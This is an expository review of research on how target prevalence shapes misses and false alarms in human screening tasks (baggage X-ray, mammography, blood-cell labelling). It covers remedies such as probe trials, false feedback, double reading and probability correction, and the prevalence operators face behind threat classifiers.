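People often learn a task at one prevalence and then do it at another. In airport security, as Wolfe (2022) points out in *How one block of trials influences the next*, trainees are likely to see threats fairly often and get feedback on every answer. At the checkpoint, real threats are rare and screeners aren't told when they miss one. The mix of images used in training would hardly matter if screeners adjusted quickly to the bags in front of them, but if they keep the criterion they learned, that criterion could affect their errors long after training ends.

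### Practising on frequent or rare signals

In vigilance experiments published in 1964 and 1967, Colquhoun and Baddeley found that people who did a pretest in which 18% of events were signals detected more signals in a later session than people whose pretest had 2%. The later session also had either 18% or 2% signals, and the experiments covered all four combinations. Signals differed from other events in brightness in one task and in loudness in another. Reece (1973) describes the experiments in a master's thesis, *Factors Affecting Performance Decrement in Vigilance Tasks*.

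People who trained on frequent signals did better afterwards, whether signals were then frequent or rare. *Vigilance and Target Detection* (Warm, 1993), a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, lists five studies with this result, including both by Colquhoun and Baddeley.

"Better" here means they detected more signals, which a looser criterion would achieve while also producing more false alarms. Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *Signal Probability and Vigilance*, gave five groups a 40-minute visual task with signal probabilities from 2% to 36%. Detections and false alarms rose together, as they do when a criterion loosens. Practice on frequent signals probably also loosens the criterion.

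This may explain part of the vigilance decrement, the fall in detections during a long watch. According to Warm's chapter, the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it comes in the first 15. Often d' stays the same while the criterion rises, perhaps because people are learning how rare the signals are. But Reece notes that a short rest restores performance to its initial level. A rest should not change anyone's estimate of how common signals are, so learning can be only part of the explanation.

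### Does it help to announce the new prevalence?

In search tasks, telling people that prevalence has changed, which would be the simplest way to correct an outdated habit, has had little effect on misses. *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times* (Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe, 2011) describes four experiments by Lau and Huang (2010). In the first two, observers learned that one background colour meant a 50% chance of a target and another meant 10%. This was true in some blocks, but in others the colour was irrelevant and prevalence never changed. The colours affected how long people searched before answering "no target", but the miss rate depended on the actual prevalence. In the other two experiments, the colours were always accurate, yet the miss rate still followed the overall prevalence.

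Ishibashi and colleagues ran a similar test with simulated baggage and 15 observers. Before each bag, a plus sign or an asterisk indicated how likely a target was. One block mixed trials at 50% and 6% prevalence, for 20% overall, and another mixed trials at 50% and 94%, for 80% overall. Observers had to learn from experience what the symbols meant, and they largely succeeded, estimating prevalence at 13% for the 6% symbol and 88% for the 94% symbol. They gave up sooner after the 6% symbol and searched longer after the 94% symbol, but neither symbol reliably changed their miss rate.

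An ideal observer would have responded much more strongly. In an earlier experiment with the same kind of images, d' was about 3.6. With that d' and equal payoffs, an ideal observer would miss about 4% of targets after the 50% symbol and 15% after the 6% symbol. Each person saw only about ten targets after the 6% symbol, so a small effect could easily have gone undetected, but a difference between 4% and 15% should have been visible across 15 people.

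Announcing the prevalence seems to work better when people judge a single object. In *Dissociation in decision bias mechanism between probabilistic information and previous decision*, cues about target probability biased people's detection of an ambiguous stimulus, regardless of their answer on the previous trial. Cues also shifted the criterion in Zheng and colleagues' dot task, and students who knew the share of cancerous blood cells adjusted to it without feedback. The reason for the difference is unclear. Ishibashi and colleagues suggest that explicit expectations may affect the quitting threshold more than the criterion for each item, but the single-object results show that the criterion can shift too.

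Like Littlefair and colleagues, Reed and colleagues, in work published from 2011 onwards, gave radiologists different information about how common abnormalities were. Wolfe summarizes such research as showing that people look harder when they expect to find something. They do not necessarily find more, and Littlefair's radiologists did not reliably do so.

### Carrying a criterion into work without feedback

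The feedback experiments also provide evidence of persistence, because each participant did the task once with feedback and once without. In the colour experiment by Lyu and colleagues, 25 people had feedback first. They finished that part at 10% prevalence, then started the part without feedback at 50%. Although blue dots were common again, these people were stricter about calling dots blue than they had been at the start of the first part, and even rejected some of the bluest dots. People who did the two parts in the opposite order began both with about the same criterion.

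In the colour task, people who had feedback first still became more willing to say "blue" when blue dots later became rare, but they started from this stricter point. In the version with bumpy and rounded shapes, people who had feedback first did not shift, and their answers without feedback resembled those they had just given with feedback at 10% prevalence.

The blood-cell study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe allows a more exact comparison. People judged a block of 120 cells, half of them cancerous, without feedback. The table shows their criterion in that block, grouped by what they had done just before it.

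| Observers | Just before this block | c |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Practice at 50% prevalence, with feedback | 0.04 |
| Novices | 240 cells at 20% prevalence, with feedback | 0.89 |
| Professionals | Nothing | 0.37 |
| Professionals | 240 cells at 20% prevalence, with feedback | 0.55 |

The difference is large for novices. Their d' was about 0.8 without feedback, so a criterion of 0.89 means missing roughly 69% of the cancerous cells, compared with 36% at a criterion of 0.04. The higher criterion did not drift back towards neutral. It was 0.83 in the first 60 trials and 0.91 in the last 60, a difference that could be chance. There were only 12 novices in the feedback-first group and 13 in the other, but a gap of 0.85 between their criteria is hard to attribute to sampling error.

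Wolfe's own study is much larger. Over six days, 803 people, many of them medical students, used a phone app for labelling medical images to judge whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles. The images came in blocks of 80, and the app randomly assigned each block 20% or 50% melanomas, with or without feedback. Wolfe analysed 2,080 pairs of consecutive blocks, excluding those in which someone performed close to guessing.

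People were more conservative (less willing to report a target) after a block with feedback at 20% prevalence, and more liberal after one at 50%. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block. The shifts were modest, between 0.2 and 0.5 standard deviations, so after a low-prevalence block with feedback the average person was more conservative than about 58–69% of people normally were in the same condition.

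The shifts did not fade with time. They were much the same whether people began the next block within minutes or after more than two hours, sometimes days. They were also as large in the second half of the next block as in the first. Wolfe compares the effect to learning a fact rather than to the eye's temporary adaptation to bright light. The data fit this comparison, but there is less evidence for long delays because about half of the second blocks began within 15 minutes of the first.

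The liberal shift after 50% prevalence may partly correct an overly strict criterion. People who got no feedback had a criterion of about 0.3 at both prevalences, which is too strict when half of the lesions are melanomas and both errors are equally bad. Feedback at 50% would have shown people with that criterion that they missed melanomas more often than they raised false alarms. The study therefore doesn't show that people carry over an excessively liberal criterion from a setting where targets are common.

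### Removing gas cylinders from a burning building

Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) looked for that kind of excess in *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*. Forty-eight students used a motion platform to walk through smoke-filled virtual buildings, each containing 25 cylinders. They had to remove the explosive cylinders, which differed from the harmless ones only in width, and then rescue a trapped person. Half of the students trained with an average of six explosive cylinders per building (24%) and half with an average of two (8%).

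Before the test, the students were accurately told whether there would be about as many cylinders to remove as in training, many more or far fewer. Each of the four combinations of training and test had 12 students. Among students tested with two explosive cylinders, those who had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two. Among students tested with six, the number they had trained with made no difference. Students in every group missed few hazards.

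Tai and colleagues conclude that expectations formed through experience can override accurate instructions. Payoffs cannot explain the difference, because a false alarm delayed every student only slightly. But the phrase "far fewer" in the instructions is vague, and a student used to finding six hazards might take it to mean three or four. The students who trained with six hazards also saw fewer of the wide harmless cylinders that were hardest to tell from explosive ones, so they had less practice at rejecting them. Poorer discrimination could therefore account for some of their errors.

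The test was also short. Each student had six trials of at most two and a half minutes, and an explosion ended one of them early. A student tested with two hazards per building could have come across only about a dozen in all. The test shows that one sentence of instruction did not immediately cancel the training, but not how long the effect would have lasted. Also, unlike in training, students did not learn at the end of each test trial whether they had removed every hazard.

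The result was the same when an alarm sounded and an explosion threatened. Students rated the pressure in these sessions at 4.9 out of 10, compared with 2.9 in the calmer ones. However, neither their heart rate nor their facial muscle activity differed reliably, so the experiment is a weak guide to behaviour under severe stress.

### How fast do people readjust?

The shortest estimates of how long a habit lasts come from searches in which people could follow the change in prevalence. Wolfe and Van Wert made prevalence rise and fall in a wave and found that observers' criterion lagged behind it. They inferred that people estimate prevalence from about the last four dozen trials, while Wolfe's later paper puts the figure at two to three dozen. Tai and colleagues describe another experiment in which prevalence changed halfway through 600 trials and response times adjusted within ten trials that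 contained a target. If adjusting takes ten targets, it would take about 20 trials at 50% prevalence but 500 at 2%.

Any single trial seems to have little effect. Ishibashi and colleagues found no reliable relation between how long observers searched simulated baggage before answering "no target" and the share of targets in the last 5, 7, 10 or 20 trials. In a larger dataset from a search for a T among Ls, searches that ended in "no target" lasted 2.8 milliseconds longer for each additional percentage point of targets in the last ten trials. Going from three targets in ten to seven would add only about a tenth of a second.

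Suppose that an observer learns prevalence gradually, keeping a running estimate and moving it 1/48 of the way towards each new outcome, with a target counted as 100% and a non-target as 0%. If prevalence falls from 90% to 10%, the estimate will still be about 39% after 48 trials, and it will take about 130 trials to come within five percentage points of the new prevalence. An airport screener sees that many bags in about ten minutes, but someone who makes ten decisions a day would need about two weeks.

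This calculation assumes that the observer gets feedback after every trial. The novices who judged blood cells did not, and they showed no sign of readjusting over 120 trials. Observers in vigilance tasks seem to adjust within half an hour even without feedback, perhaps because they are surer of their answers. Someone who can hardly tell a cancerous cell from a healthy one cannot reliably notice that cancerous cells have become more common.

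Feedback should therefore speed up readjustment, but it does not erase the old habit immediately. In Wolfe's study, people who went from 20% to 50% prevalence with feedback in both blocks were still slightly too conservative in the second block. This result is compatible with a lag of a few dozen trials if people make most of the adjustment quickly and the rest slowly, but no experiment has followed the same people for long enough to show that they do.

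More varied training might also help. Tai and colleagues suggest changing the prevalence regularly during exercises, because earlier work indicates that people then rely less on what they first experienced. Giving a number instead of saying "far fewer" also seems sensible, since the students who adjusted to the share of cancerous cells without feedback had been given a percentage before every block. But Lau and Huang's observers had exact figures and their miss rate did not improve, and nobody appears to have compared exact and vague announcements directly.

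### From an hour of practice to months of training

The experiments on persistence used sessions of minutes or hours. Wolfe's participants could return over six days, but each block had only 80 images. Professional training lasts months and could create much stronger habits than a student forms by judging a few hundred dots. The highest prevalence from which a habit carried over in these experiments was 50%, so they do not show how long people would keep a criterion learned when most items were targets.

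Evidence from experienced professionals is mixed. The medical professionals who began the blood-cell task without feedback had a conservative criterion of 0.37 from the start. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe suggest that they may have brought it from work in which cancerous cells are rare. But the group had only nine people, and the prevalence at their workplaces is unknown. Novices had a neutral criterion, but unlike the professionals, they had just practised with feedback on sets in which half of the cells were cancerous, and that practice could have produced it.

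Evans and colleagues' results with breast radiologists are evidence against a fixed habit. The radiologists had spent years screening women who rarely had cancer, but those tested in the laboratory at 50% prevalence used a liberal criterion. They knew it was an experiment and probably expected more cancers than in the clinic. Experts may therefore keep different criteria for different settings and switch when they recognise a change.

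If so, a habit from training should carry over most strongly when the work looks like the training. Son, Park and Hyun provide a little evidence for this. They mixed two searches within one session, and prevalence in one search affected the other only when both used identical items. Wolfe leaves open whether a criterion would also transfer to a different task, such as from classifying single images to searching mammograms, or from an exercise that people know is training to the job itself.

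## What reduces misses of rare targets, and at what cost?

A remedy for missed rare targets can lead observers to accept weaker evidence, which increases false alarms. It can also keep them searching longer, which takes more time and often adds some false alarms. Or it can make them better at telling targets from non-targets, which requires training, clearer images or more people reading each image.

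The usual formulas assume that the suspicion curves for harmless bags and bags with targets are equally wide, so they probably overstate how many extra targets baggage screeners find when a looser criterion raises false alarms by a given amount. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, cites studies in which the curve for harmless images was about 0.6 times as wide as the curve for images with targets. Suppose a screener finds 60% of targets and flags 2% of harmless bags, then loosens the criterion until they flag 10% of harmless bags. With equally wide curves, they would find 85% of targets. With a ratio of 0.6, they would find 76%, and their measured d' would fall by 0.3 although they see as well as before.

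### Short bursts of common targets

The only remedy that worked for Wolfe and colleagues in 2007 was a short burst of frequent targets in the middle of a search for rare ones, as described in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). Half of the displays in the burst contained a gun or a knife, and observers got feedback on every answer. The image stayed on the screen with any target circled in red, and observers saw a message praising them for finding it or telling them they had missed it. Outside the burst, targets remained rare and there was no feedback. Observers missed fewer of the rare targets but raised more false alarms, as one would expect from a looser criterion for reporting a target.

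Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* compares the burst to a booster shot and suggests that radiologists might benefit from a similar warm-up. The benefit could last a while, since Wolfe found that practice with frequent melanomas and feedback still shifted people's criterion hours later, though by at most half a standard deviation.

Feedback on ordinary work reflects the true prevalence of targets and, when targets are rare, tends to make observers less willing to report them. Weatherford and colleagues therefore do not recommend it for ID checkers. They add that if someone already knew whether each ID was genuine, nobody would need the checker. In practice, prompt feedback on every kind of error requires planted items with known answers.

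### Keeping people searching

According to Becker and colleagues, researchers used an eye tracker to show observers which parts of a display they had not looked at, but the observers searched no more thoroughly and the low-prevalence effect stayed the same size.

*Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* tested whether being filmed would stop observers from becoming too strict about reporting a target. Becker and colleagues report that filming improved detection overall but did not shrink the gap between rare and common targets, so the low-prevalence effect remained. Any improvement in detection would still be useful at an airport, whether or not common targets benefited equally.

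Asking people to pick the item that most resembles the target greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, but checkpoint screeners using this method would select something in every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore also asked whether the selected item was a target, and the effect returned in the answers to that question.

Rest breaks do not seem to help much either. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes. But when Buser and colleagues had screeners inspect images for an hour in a laboratory, those who took a ten-minute break every 20 minutes did no better than those who worked straight through. In a four-month airport study, screeners' hit rate fell with time on task only when they had to inspect many images per minute. A slower pace may therefore protect detection better than a shorter shift, but it would lengthen queues.

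### Planting known targets in the work

Becker and colleagues tested whether scattering extra targets through the task would help as much as presenting them in a burst. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays without feedback, and 10% of the displays contained a T. In another block, the team added 50 displays with feedback. Some students saw these in a burst, with a target in half of them. Others got "probe trials", which all had a target and appeared at random among the real trials, raising the overall prevalence from 10% to 25%.

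Both methods helped students find more of the real targets, and neither was reliably better than the other. Students took about 0.23 seconds (8%) longer to answer "no target", and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

The benefit depended heavily on which targets the probes contained. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O, and the team varied how many of the probes contained each letter. The table gives the average gain in the hit rate, in standard deviations.

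| Share of probes with this letter | Gain in hit rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.16 |
| 20% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 0.60 |
| 100% | 0.82 |

Students got no better at finding a letter that never appeared in the probes (the small drop could be chance). This is a serious limitation for airports, where a new kind of threat may not resemble anything in the library of test images. The probes need not match the targets exactly, since the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were different examples from those in the rest of the search, although a gun still looks more like another gun than like a bomb.

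Eye movements help explain the poor transfer. With 80% of probes containing one letter and 20% the other, 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets, compared with 68.0% without probes. The share of targets they never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, which accounts for most of the gain. Yet in displays without a target, they inspected about as many items as they did without probes, roughly 16.5 out of 24. They looked earlier at items that resembled the more common probe, such as Qs when most probes were Os, so they were searching in a better order for that letter rather than searching longer.

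Becker and colleagues interpret the steady false alarm rate as evidence that probes improve sensitivity. The eye movements support this, but the false alarms are weak evidence because the letters were so easy to tell apart. If the false alarm rate was 1% without probes, a criterion loose enough to produce the rise in hits from 68.0% to 75.6% would increase false alarms only to about 1.8%, or one more per student. A search with ambiguous images could show a much larger increase in false alarms.

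Airports already plant targets using threat image projection (TIP), which inserts a picture of a fictional gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. When the screener flags it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor staff, and in the United States screeners whose monthly score falls too low must take further training.

Evidence that threat image projection (TIP) reduces misses is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection improved at airports that adopted TIP, compared with airports that did not, and screeners found the work more engaging. But the airports that adopted TIP may have made other improvements too, and we can't tell from higher detection whether screeners also stopped more harmless bags. Outsiders can't easily check because the performance data are classified.

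Airports also show artificial targets much less often than laboratory experiments do. According to Buser, airports insert fictional threats into about 1–4% of images, whereas probes made up a sixth of the displays in Becker's first experiment. If an airport used 2% and divided the images evenly among 20 kinds of threat, each kind would appear in 0.1% of bags, about as rarely as the items that players of the Airport Scanner game mostly missed. That is still far more often than real bombs appear, and if misses vary with the logarithm of prevalence, even a small share of fictional threats could help. In *The Influence of Real-World Factors on Threat Detection Performance*, Godwin (2008) found that airport screeners missed more targets when the targets were rare and recommended using more dummy items.

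TIP scores also need cautious interpretation. Buser found that a reasonably reliable score for one screener takes about 100 test images, or 2,500 to 10,000 bags at the usual rates. Riz à Porta and colleagues judged a third of the images to be unrealistic, so screeners may sometimes notice that an image was badly inserted rather than recognise a threat. But Buser also compared TIP scores with covert tests, in which people try to carry real threats through the checkpoint, and concluded that TIP can be a valid measure of real detection.

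Planting cancers among screening mammograms would take a lot of extra reading. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 115 per 100,000. To raise prevalence to 10%, a clinic would have to add about 110 images of known cancers to every 1,000 real cases. Adding 9 would raise it to 1%, but readers at Evans and colleagues' clinic still missed 30% of the test cancers when planted cases brought prevalence to about 1%. They got no feedback on those cases, though feedback might have helped.

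The Australian comparison also found that inserting such test cases, or "catch trials", did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people read each image. Double screening itself reduces misses, so catch trials may still help, but a clinic with two readers has little reason to replace one of them with test cases in the hope of finding more cancers.

### False feedback, appeals and rewards

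Instead of planting targets, an employer could try to make observers worry more about misses. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Kunar and colleagues tested several ways to do this. Untrained observers searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, the researchers told some observers that they were missing around 40% of cancers when most people missed 20%, but both figures were invented. Other groups signed a pledge to do their best or read a passage about the lives that better screening might save.

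Each comparison in the table is between two groups of 20 people, and the differences are in standard deviations.

| Intervention | Search | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report of too many misses | Mammograms | 1.63 lower | 1.29 higher |
| False report of too many misses and false alarms | Mammograms | No reliable change | 1.03 higher |
| Signed pledge | Letters | 0.79 lower | No reliable change |
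| Signed pledge | Mammograms | No reliable change | No reliable change |
| Passage on medical importance | Mammograms | 0.87 lower | No reliable change |

False feedback about misses had the largest effect, but it mainly loosened observers' criterion for reporting a target. Observers also took longer to answer "no target". Telling others that they were doing better than average did not change their errors. In an earlier experiment, Schwark and colleagues falsely told observers on 20% of target-absent trials that they had missed a target. This also reduced misses and increased false alarms.

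Results were worse when observers who were told that they were missing too many cancers were also falsely told that they were raising too many false alarms. They raised more false alarms and did not reliably miss fewer cancers. Changing their criterion could not reduce both errors, and the report did not help them recognise a cancer.

The passage about the importance of screening seems to offer a better tradeoff, since misses fell without a detectable rise in false alarms. However, the criterion loosened somewhat and d' did not reliably change, so false alarms may have risen by too little to detect with 40 people. Radiologists also already know why their work matters, so a reminder may help them less than it helps students.

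Money can also help reduce misses. Kunar and colleagues describe an experiment by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which payments for correct answers and penalties for misses reduced the low-prevalence effect. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*) had people look for several targets that differed in prevalence. A high reward for the rarer targets reduced the effect. In their task without rewards, performance improved gradually with each target's prevalence, so people seem able to divide their effort among more than two targets.

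Signal detection theory predicts that such payments will loosen the criterion, but they might have to be very large. At 2% prevalence, a miss must cost 49 times as much as a false alarm to bring an ideal observer back to a neutral criterion. For people who under-weight rewards and likelihood as much as Zheng and colleagues' participants did, the ratio would have to exceed 6,000. This figure is a long extrapolation from the tested ratio of three, but it suggests that modest bonuses will not cancel the effect of very low prevalence. Real threats are also too rare for screeners to earn bonuses by finding them, so an airport would have to pay bonuses for finding planted threats.

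### Training people to recognise more

Practice improves sensitivity, though the skill may be narrow. In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening*, by McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, observers searched for knives in cluttered bags over five sessions and became faster and more sensitive. Eye movements showed that the whole gain in sensitivity came from recognising knives better, not from scanning more effectively. Performance declined when the targets were unfamiliar, so training on a fixed set of threats has the same weakness as probes that always contain the same letter.

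One way around this is to teach people what harmless items look like. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* reports a method that teaches novices to recognise permitted items, so that anything they cannot identify stands out. The method improved sensitivity in a simulated baggage search. However, the study compared novices only with other novices and tested none of them before training. Experienced screeners may benefit less because they already know many harmless items.

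### When more readers help, and when they don't

A second reader can catch targets that the first one missed. If each reader misses 30% of targets and flags 10% of harmless images, and their errors are independent, a clinic that acts when either reader flags an image will miss 9% of targets and flag 19% of harmless images. In practice the readers' errors overlap, so misses fall less and false alarms rise less than these figures suggest.

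How much the misses overlap between repeated readings depends on the targets. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets may be almost entirely random, whereas people tend to miss the same faint targets repeatedly. Another reading should therefore catch many of the missed visible targets but fewer of the faint ones. A simple intervention that drew attention to the faint targets reduced these errors somewhat.

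Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in 2021 that double reading reduced misses of rare targets. Kunar and colleagues list the 2007 experiments as evidence that double reading reduces the low-prevalence effect, while Becker and colleagues list them as evidence that it does not. Both could be right if pairs missed fewer targets than individuals but still missed a larger share when targets were rare.

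A majority vote is riskier than acting on any one reader's suspicion. Suppose that each of three people has the same chance p of judging an image correctly, and that their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Subtracting p gives the gain over a single person:

p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

The formula gives a positive value when p is above one half and a negative value when p is below it. Epping and colleagues use it to explain why votes increased misses among the students who judged blood cells at 10% prevalence. On average, these students found only 48.9% of the cancerous cells.

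Voting reduces accuracy only slightly when p is just under one half. For three students at 48.9%, the formula gives 48.4%. But an average can cover both obvious cells, which a vote classifies more accurately, and difficult ones, which it gets wrong more often.

If the voting rule were changed so that one "cancerous" vote out of three was enough, the same students would find 87% of the cancerous cells. If each student had a false alarm rate of 5%, the group's rate would be 14%. For every 1,000 cells at 10% prevalence, the group would find about 38 more cancerous cells but raise about 83 more false alarms.

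### Balanced feedback and probability answers

Epping and colleagues also ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app whose users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants judged whether white blood cells were cancerous. They received feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers and counted towards the prizes. They received no feedback on the rest, 20% of which were cancerous for all participants. Among the feedback images, 20% were cancerous for some participants and 50% for others. Within each group, some participants answered yes or no and others gave a probability on a slider.

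Participants whose feedback matched the true prevalence missed about 35–40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on 10–15% of the others. With balanced feedback, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer together. The share of cancerous cells among all images increased only to 30%, so the feedback images seem to have influenced participants more than their number alone would explain.

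The prizes could also explain the result. The images that counted toward them were not labeled, so anyone who wanted to win had good reason to use the criterion that suited the feedback images for every image. The experiment shows that a platform can shift people's criterion by changing the feedback images, but not whether the shift came from changes in their beliefs about prevalence or in their incentives.

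Probability answers allow a correction afterwards. If p is the stated probability and q the corrected one, Epping and colleagues use

ln[q / (1 − q)] = α × ln[p / (1 − p)] + β

Here α stretches or compresses the answers, and β moves them all up or down. The team chose both values to fit the images with known answers.

Correcting each person's answers separately and counting anything above 50% as "cancerous" raised misses in the group with 20% feedback to 58% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. These rates are close to optimal under signal detection theory. The original error rates imply a d' of about 1.5, and at 20% prevalence with equal payoffs, an ideal observer with that d' would also miss 58% and would raise false alarms on 5%. The correction shifted people's answers as far towards "no" as the odds justified, which they had been reluctant to do by themselves. An accurate probability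 does not reduce misses if the cut-off for action is set as though both errors were equally bad.

Correcting the group's answer worked much better. The team averaged nine people's corrected probabilities and then corrected the average. The second correction was needed because nine people have more evidence between them than any one person, but the average of their cautious answers is still cautious. About three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were cancerous. Misses fell to about 9%, compared with 28% when nine yes-or-no answers were decided by majority, and false alarms stayed around 3%. The method requires nine judgements per image.

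Neural networks trained on these labels largely repeated the pattern of errors. Those trained on the majority yes-or-no labels from the group with 20% feedback missed 24% of the cancerous cells, slightly below the miss rate of the labels.

### Is it acceptable to mislead operators?

A looser criterion reduces the harm from missed cancers and weapons but increases the harm to people who are wrongly stopped or recalled. Kunar and colleagues cite research in which women recalled unnecessarily remained anxious for up to a year, and some later delayed or declined screening. An employer may reasonably decide that fewer misses are worth this harm, but if it uses false feedback to loosen the criterion, the operators don't know they are carrying out that decision.

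False bad news may not work for long, either. Kunar and colleagues invented plausible figures but did not check whether observers believed them, and the experiment used 500 images. Screeners who received bad news every month could compare scores with their colleagues and discover that everyone was supposedly below average. They might then distrust accurate feedback too. Observers who got false bad news also reported less effort and motivation than those who got false good news.

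Planted targets need less deception because screeners know that TIP exists, and the system tells them when they have found a fictional threat. They are uncertain whether a threat in a particular bag is real, but they are not misled about how their work is organised. Becker and colleagues found that planted targets helped whether or not feedback identified them afterwards, and they recommend feedback because it ensures that people see the targets they missed.

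Epping and colleagues note that annotators usually cannot see how a platform chooses its test images, but they did not test whether balanced feedback still reduces misses if the platform explains this. It might in search tasks, because Lau and Huang's observers continued to miss targets according to the actual prevalence, whatever prevalence a cue indicated. People who judge single objects respond more to stated odds, so an explanation could undo more of the feedback's effect on them.

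Inflated expectations can also do harm when operators act on them directly. In a study by Tai and colleagues, students who had trained with many explosive cylinders removed more harmless ones when hazards became rare. Epping and colleagues suggest using separate sets of test images, one with the true prevalence to measure performance and one with a higher prevalence to give feedback. Managers could then at least see how the higher-prevalence feedback affects false alarms under real conditions.

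Asking operators for probabilities avoids having to manipulate their beliefs. The operator reports how likely a threat is, and the employer sets the cut-off openly. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the right policy is to act on anything above 2%. But operators would then have to distinguish a 1% chance from a 3% chance, and checking whether they can takes thousands of items with known answers.

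## What share of targets does an operator see behind a threat classifier?

Planted test images raise the share of targets among the items an operator sees, usually by a few percentage points. A threat classifier, an automated system that labels items, people or radar tracks as threats or non-threats, can change that share far more. When a classifier examines everything first, operators often inspect only the items it flags. Threats are much more common among flagged items than among all items, and much rarer among the items the classifier clears.

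Suppose 10,000 bags pass through a classifier and 100 of them contain a threat. The classifier flags 95% of the bags with threats (95 bags) and 5% of the harmless ones (495 bags). An operator who reviews these 590 flagged bags sees a target prevalence of 16%, compared with 1% among all the bags. The other 5 threats are among the 9,410 cleared bags, where the prevalence is 0.05%.

The 16% is the classifier's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its alerts that are real. It depends on the prevalence p and on the classifier's hit rate H and false alarm rate F. Threats that trigger an alert make up pH of all items, and harmless items that trigger one make up (1 − p)F, so

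PPV = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

By the same reasoning, the share of threats among cleared items is

p(1 − H) / [p(1 − H) + (1 − p)(1 − F)]

The arithmetic is easier with odds. The odds that a bag contains a threat start at 1 to 99. An alert multiplies them by the likelihood ratio H/F, which is 19 here, so they become 19 to 99. A clearance multiplies the starting odds by (1 − H)/(1 − F), which is 1/19, so they become 1 to 1,881.

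In *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, Pollanen (2026) calculates the likelihood ratio needed to reach a given PPV. For half of the alerts to be real at 1% prevalence, a classifier must be 99 times as likely to flag a threat as a harmless item. At 5% prevalence, a ratio of 19 is enough. The formula holds for any yes-or-no test. Pollanen applies it to tools that predict which defendants will be arrested for a violent offence while awaiting trial, and estimates their ratios at only about 2 to 6.

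### Reviewing alerts and auditing cleared items

About one in six of the bags that an operator reviews after an alert contains a threat. An auditor who checks the cleared bags would see a threat in about one in 1,900. Laboratory studies have covered prevalences around 16% fairly well, but few have tested prevalences below 1%. The closest evidence for the auditor's task may come from the smartphone game Airport Scanner, whose players found only 27% of the items that appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags.

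Suppose the reviewer and the auditor both have a d' of 2 and a neutral criterion. The reviewer finds 80 of the 95 threats and flags 79 harmless bags, about one false alarm for each threat found. The auditor finds 4 of the 5 threats and flags about 1,490 harmless bags, more than 350 for each threat found. If they instead use the criterion that is ideal when misses and false alarms are equally bad, the reviewer misses 43% of the threats and the auditor misses more than 99%.

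Auditing a sample doesn't help much either. If the auditor inspects a random 5% of the cleared bags, the sample has a 77% chance of containing no threats. A clean audit is therefore weak evidence that the classifier misses few threats.

A d' of 2 may also be too high for people who see the same images as the classifier. Harmless items that trigger alerts tend to look like threats, while threats in cleared bags tend not to. Education Week (2025) describes a school district whose system flagged a toy gun at a basketball game, a theatre prop sword and a colour guard's rifle. A person who relies on the same features as the classifier will find both reviewing alerts and checking cleared bags harder than screening the original mix. These tasks may not be harder for someone with other evidence, such as the contents of an opened bag or the knowledge that the drama club has a rehearsal.

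### When prevalence or the threshold changes

The next table uses the same classifier, with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false alarm rate, and changes only how common threats are.

| Threats among all items | Alerts per 10,000 items | Threats among alerts | Threats among cleared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 509 | 1.9% | 0.005% |
| 1% | 590 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 1,400 | 68% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 95% | 5% |
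| 90% | 8,600 | 99.4% | 32% |

When prevalence rises from 0.1% to 1%, alerts become more than eight times as likely to be threats, but their number grows by only 16%, so an operator could hardly notice the change from the workload. At 90% prevalence, almost all the items the operator sees are threats, as are nearly a third of the items the classifier clears.

The classifier's threshold, the score above which it raises an alert, has a similar effect. If its scores for threats and non-threats follow bell curves of equal width, a hit rate of 95% and a false alarm rate of 5% imply a d' of 3.3. The table shows the effect of moving this classifier's threshold at 1% prevalence.

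| Threats that trigger an alert | Alerts per 10,000 items | Threats among alerts | Threats among cleared items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1,759 | 5.6% | 0.01% |
| 95% | 590 | 16% | 0.05% |
| 80% | 151 | 53% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 55 | 91% | 0.5% |

Setting the threshold therefore also sets the prevalence the operator sees. A manager who wants fewer false alerts could raise that prevalence from 6% to 53% in an afternoon, with no change in the bags. An operator who wasn't told would start with a criterion suited to the old prevalence. A stricter threshold makes threats more common among both the alerts and the cleared items. Only a classifier that better distinguishes threats from non-threats can make them more common among the alerts and less common among the cleared items.

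Recalibration, which rescales scores to match observed frequencies, does not make a classifier better in this sense. Pollanen proves that it leaves the likelihood ratio at every threshold unchanged, because it keeps the items in the same order. It can make a stated probability more accurate, which is useful to an operator who sees the number.

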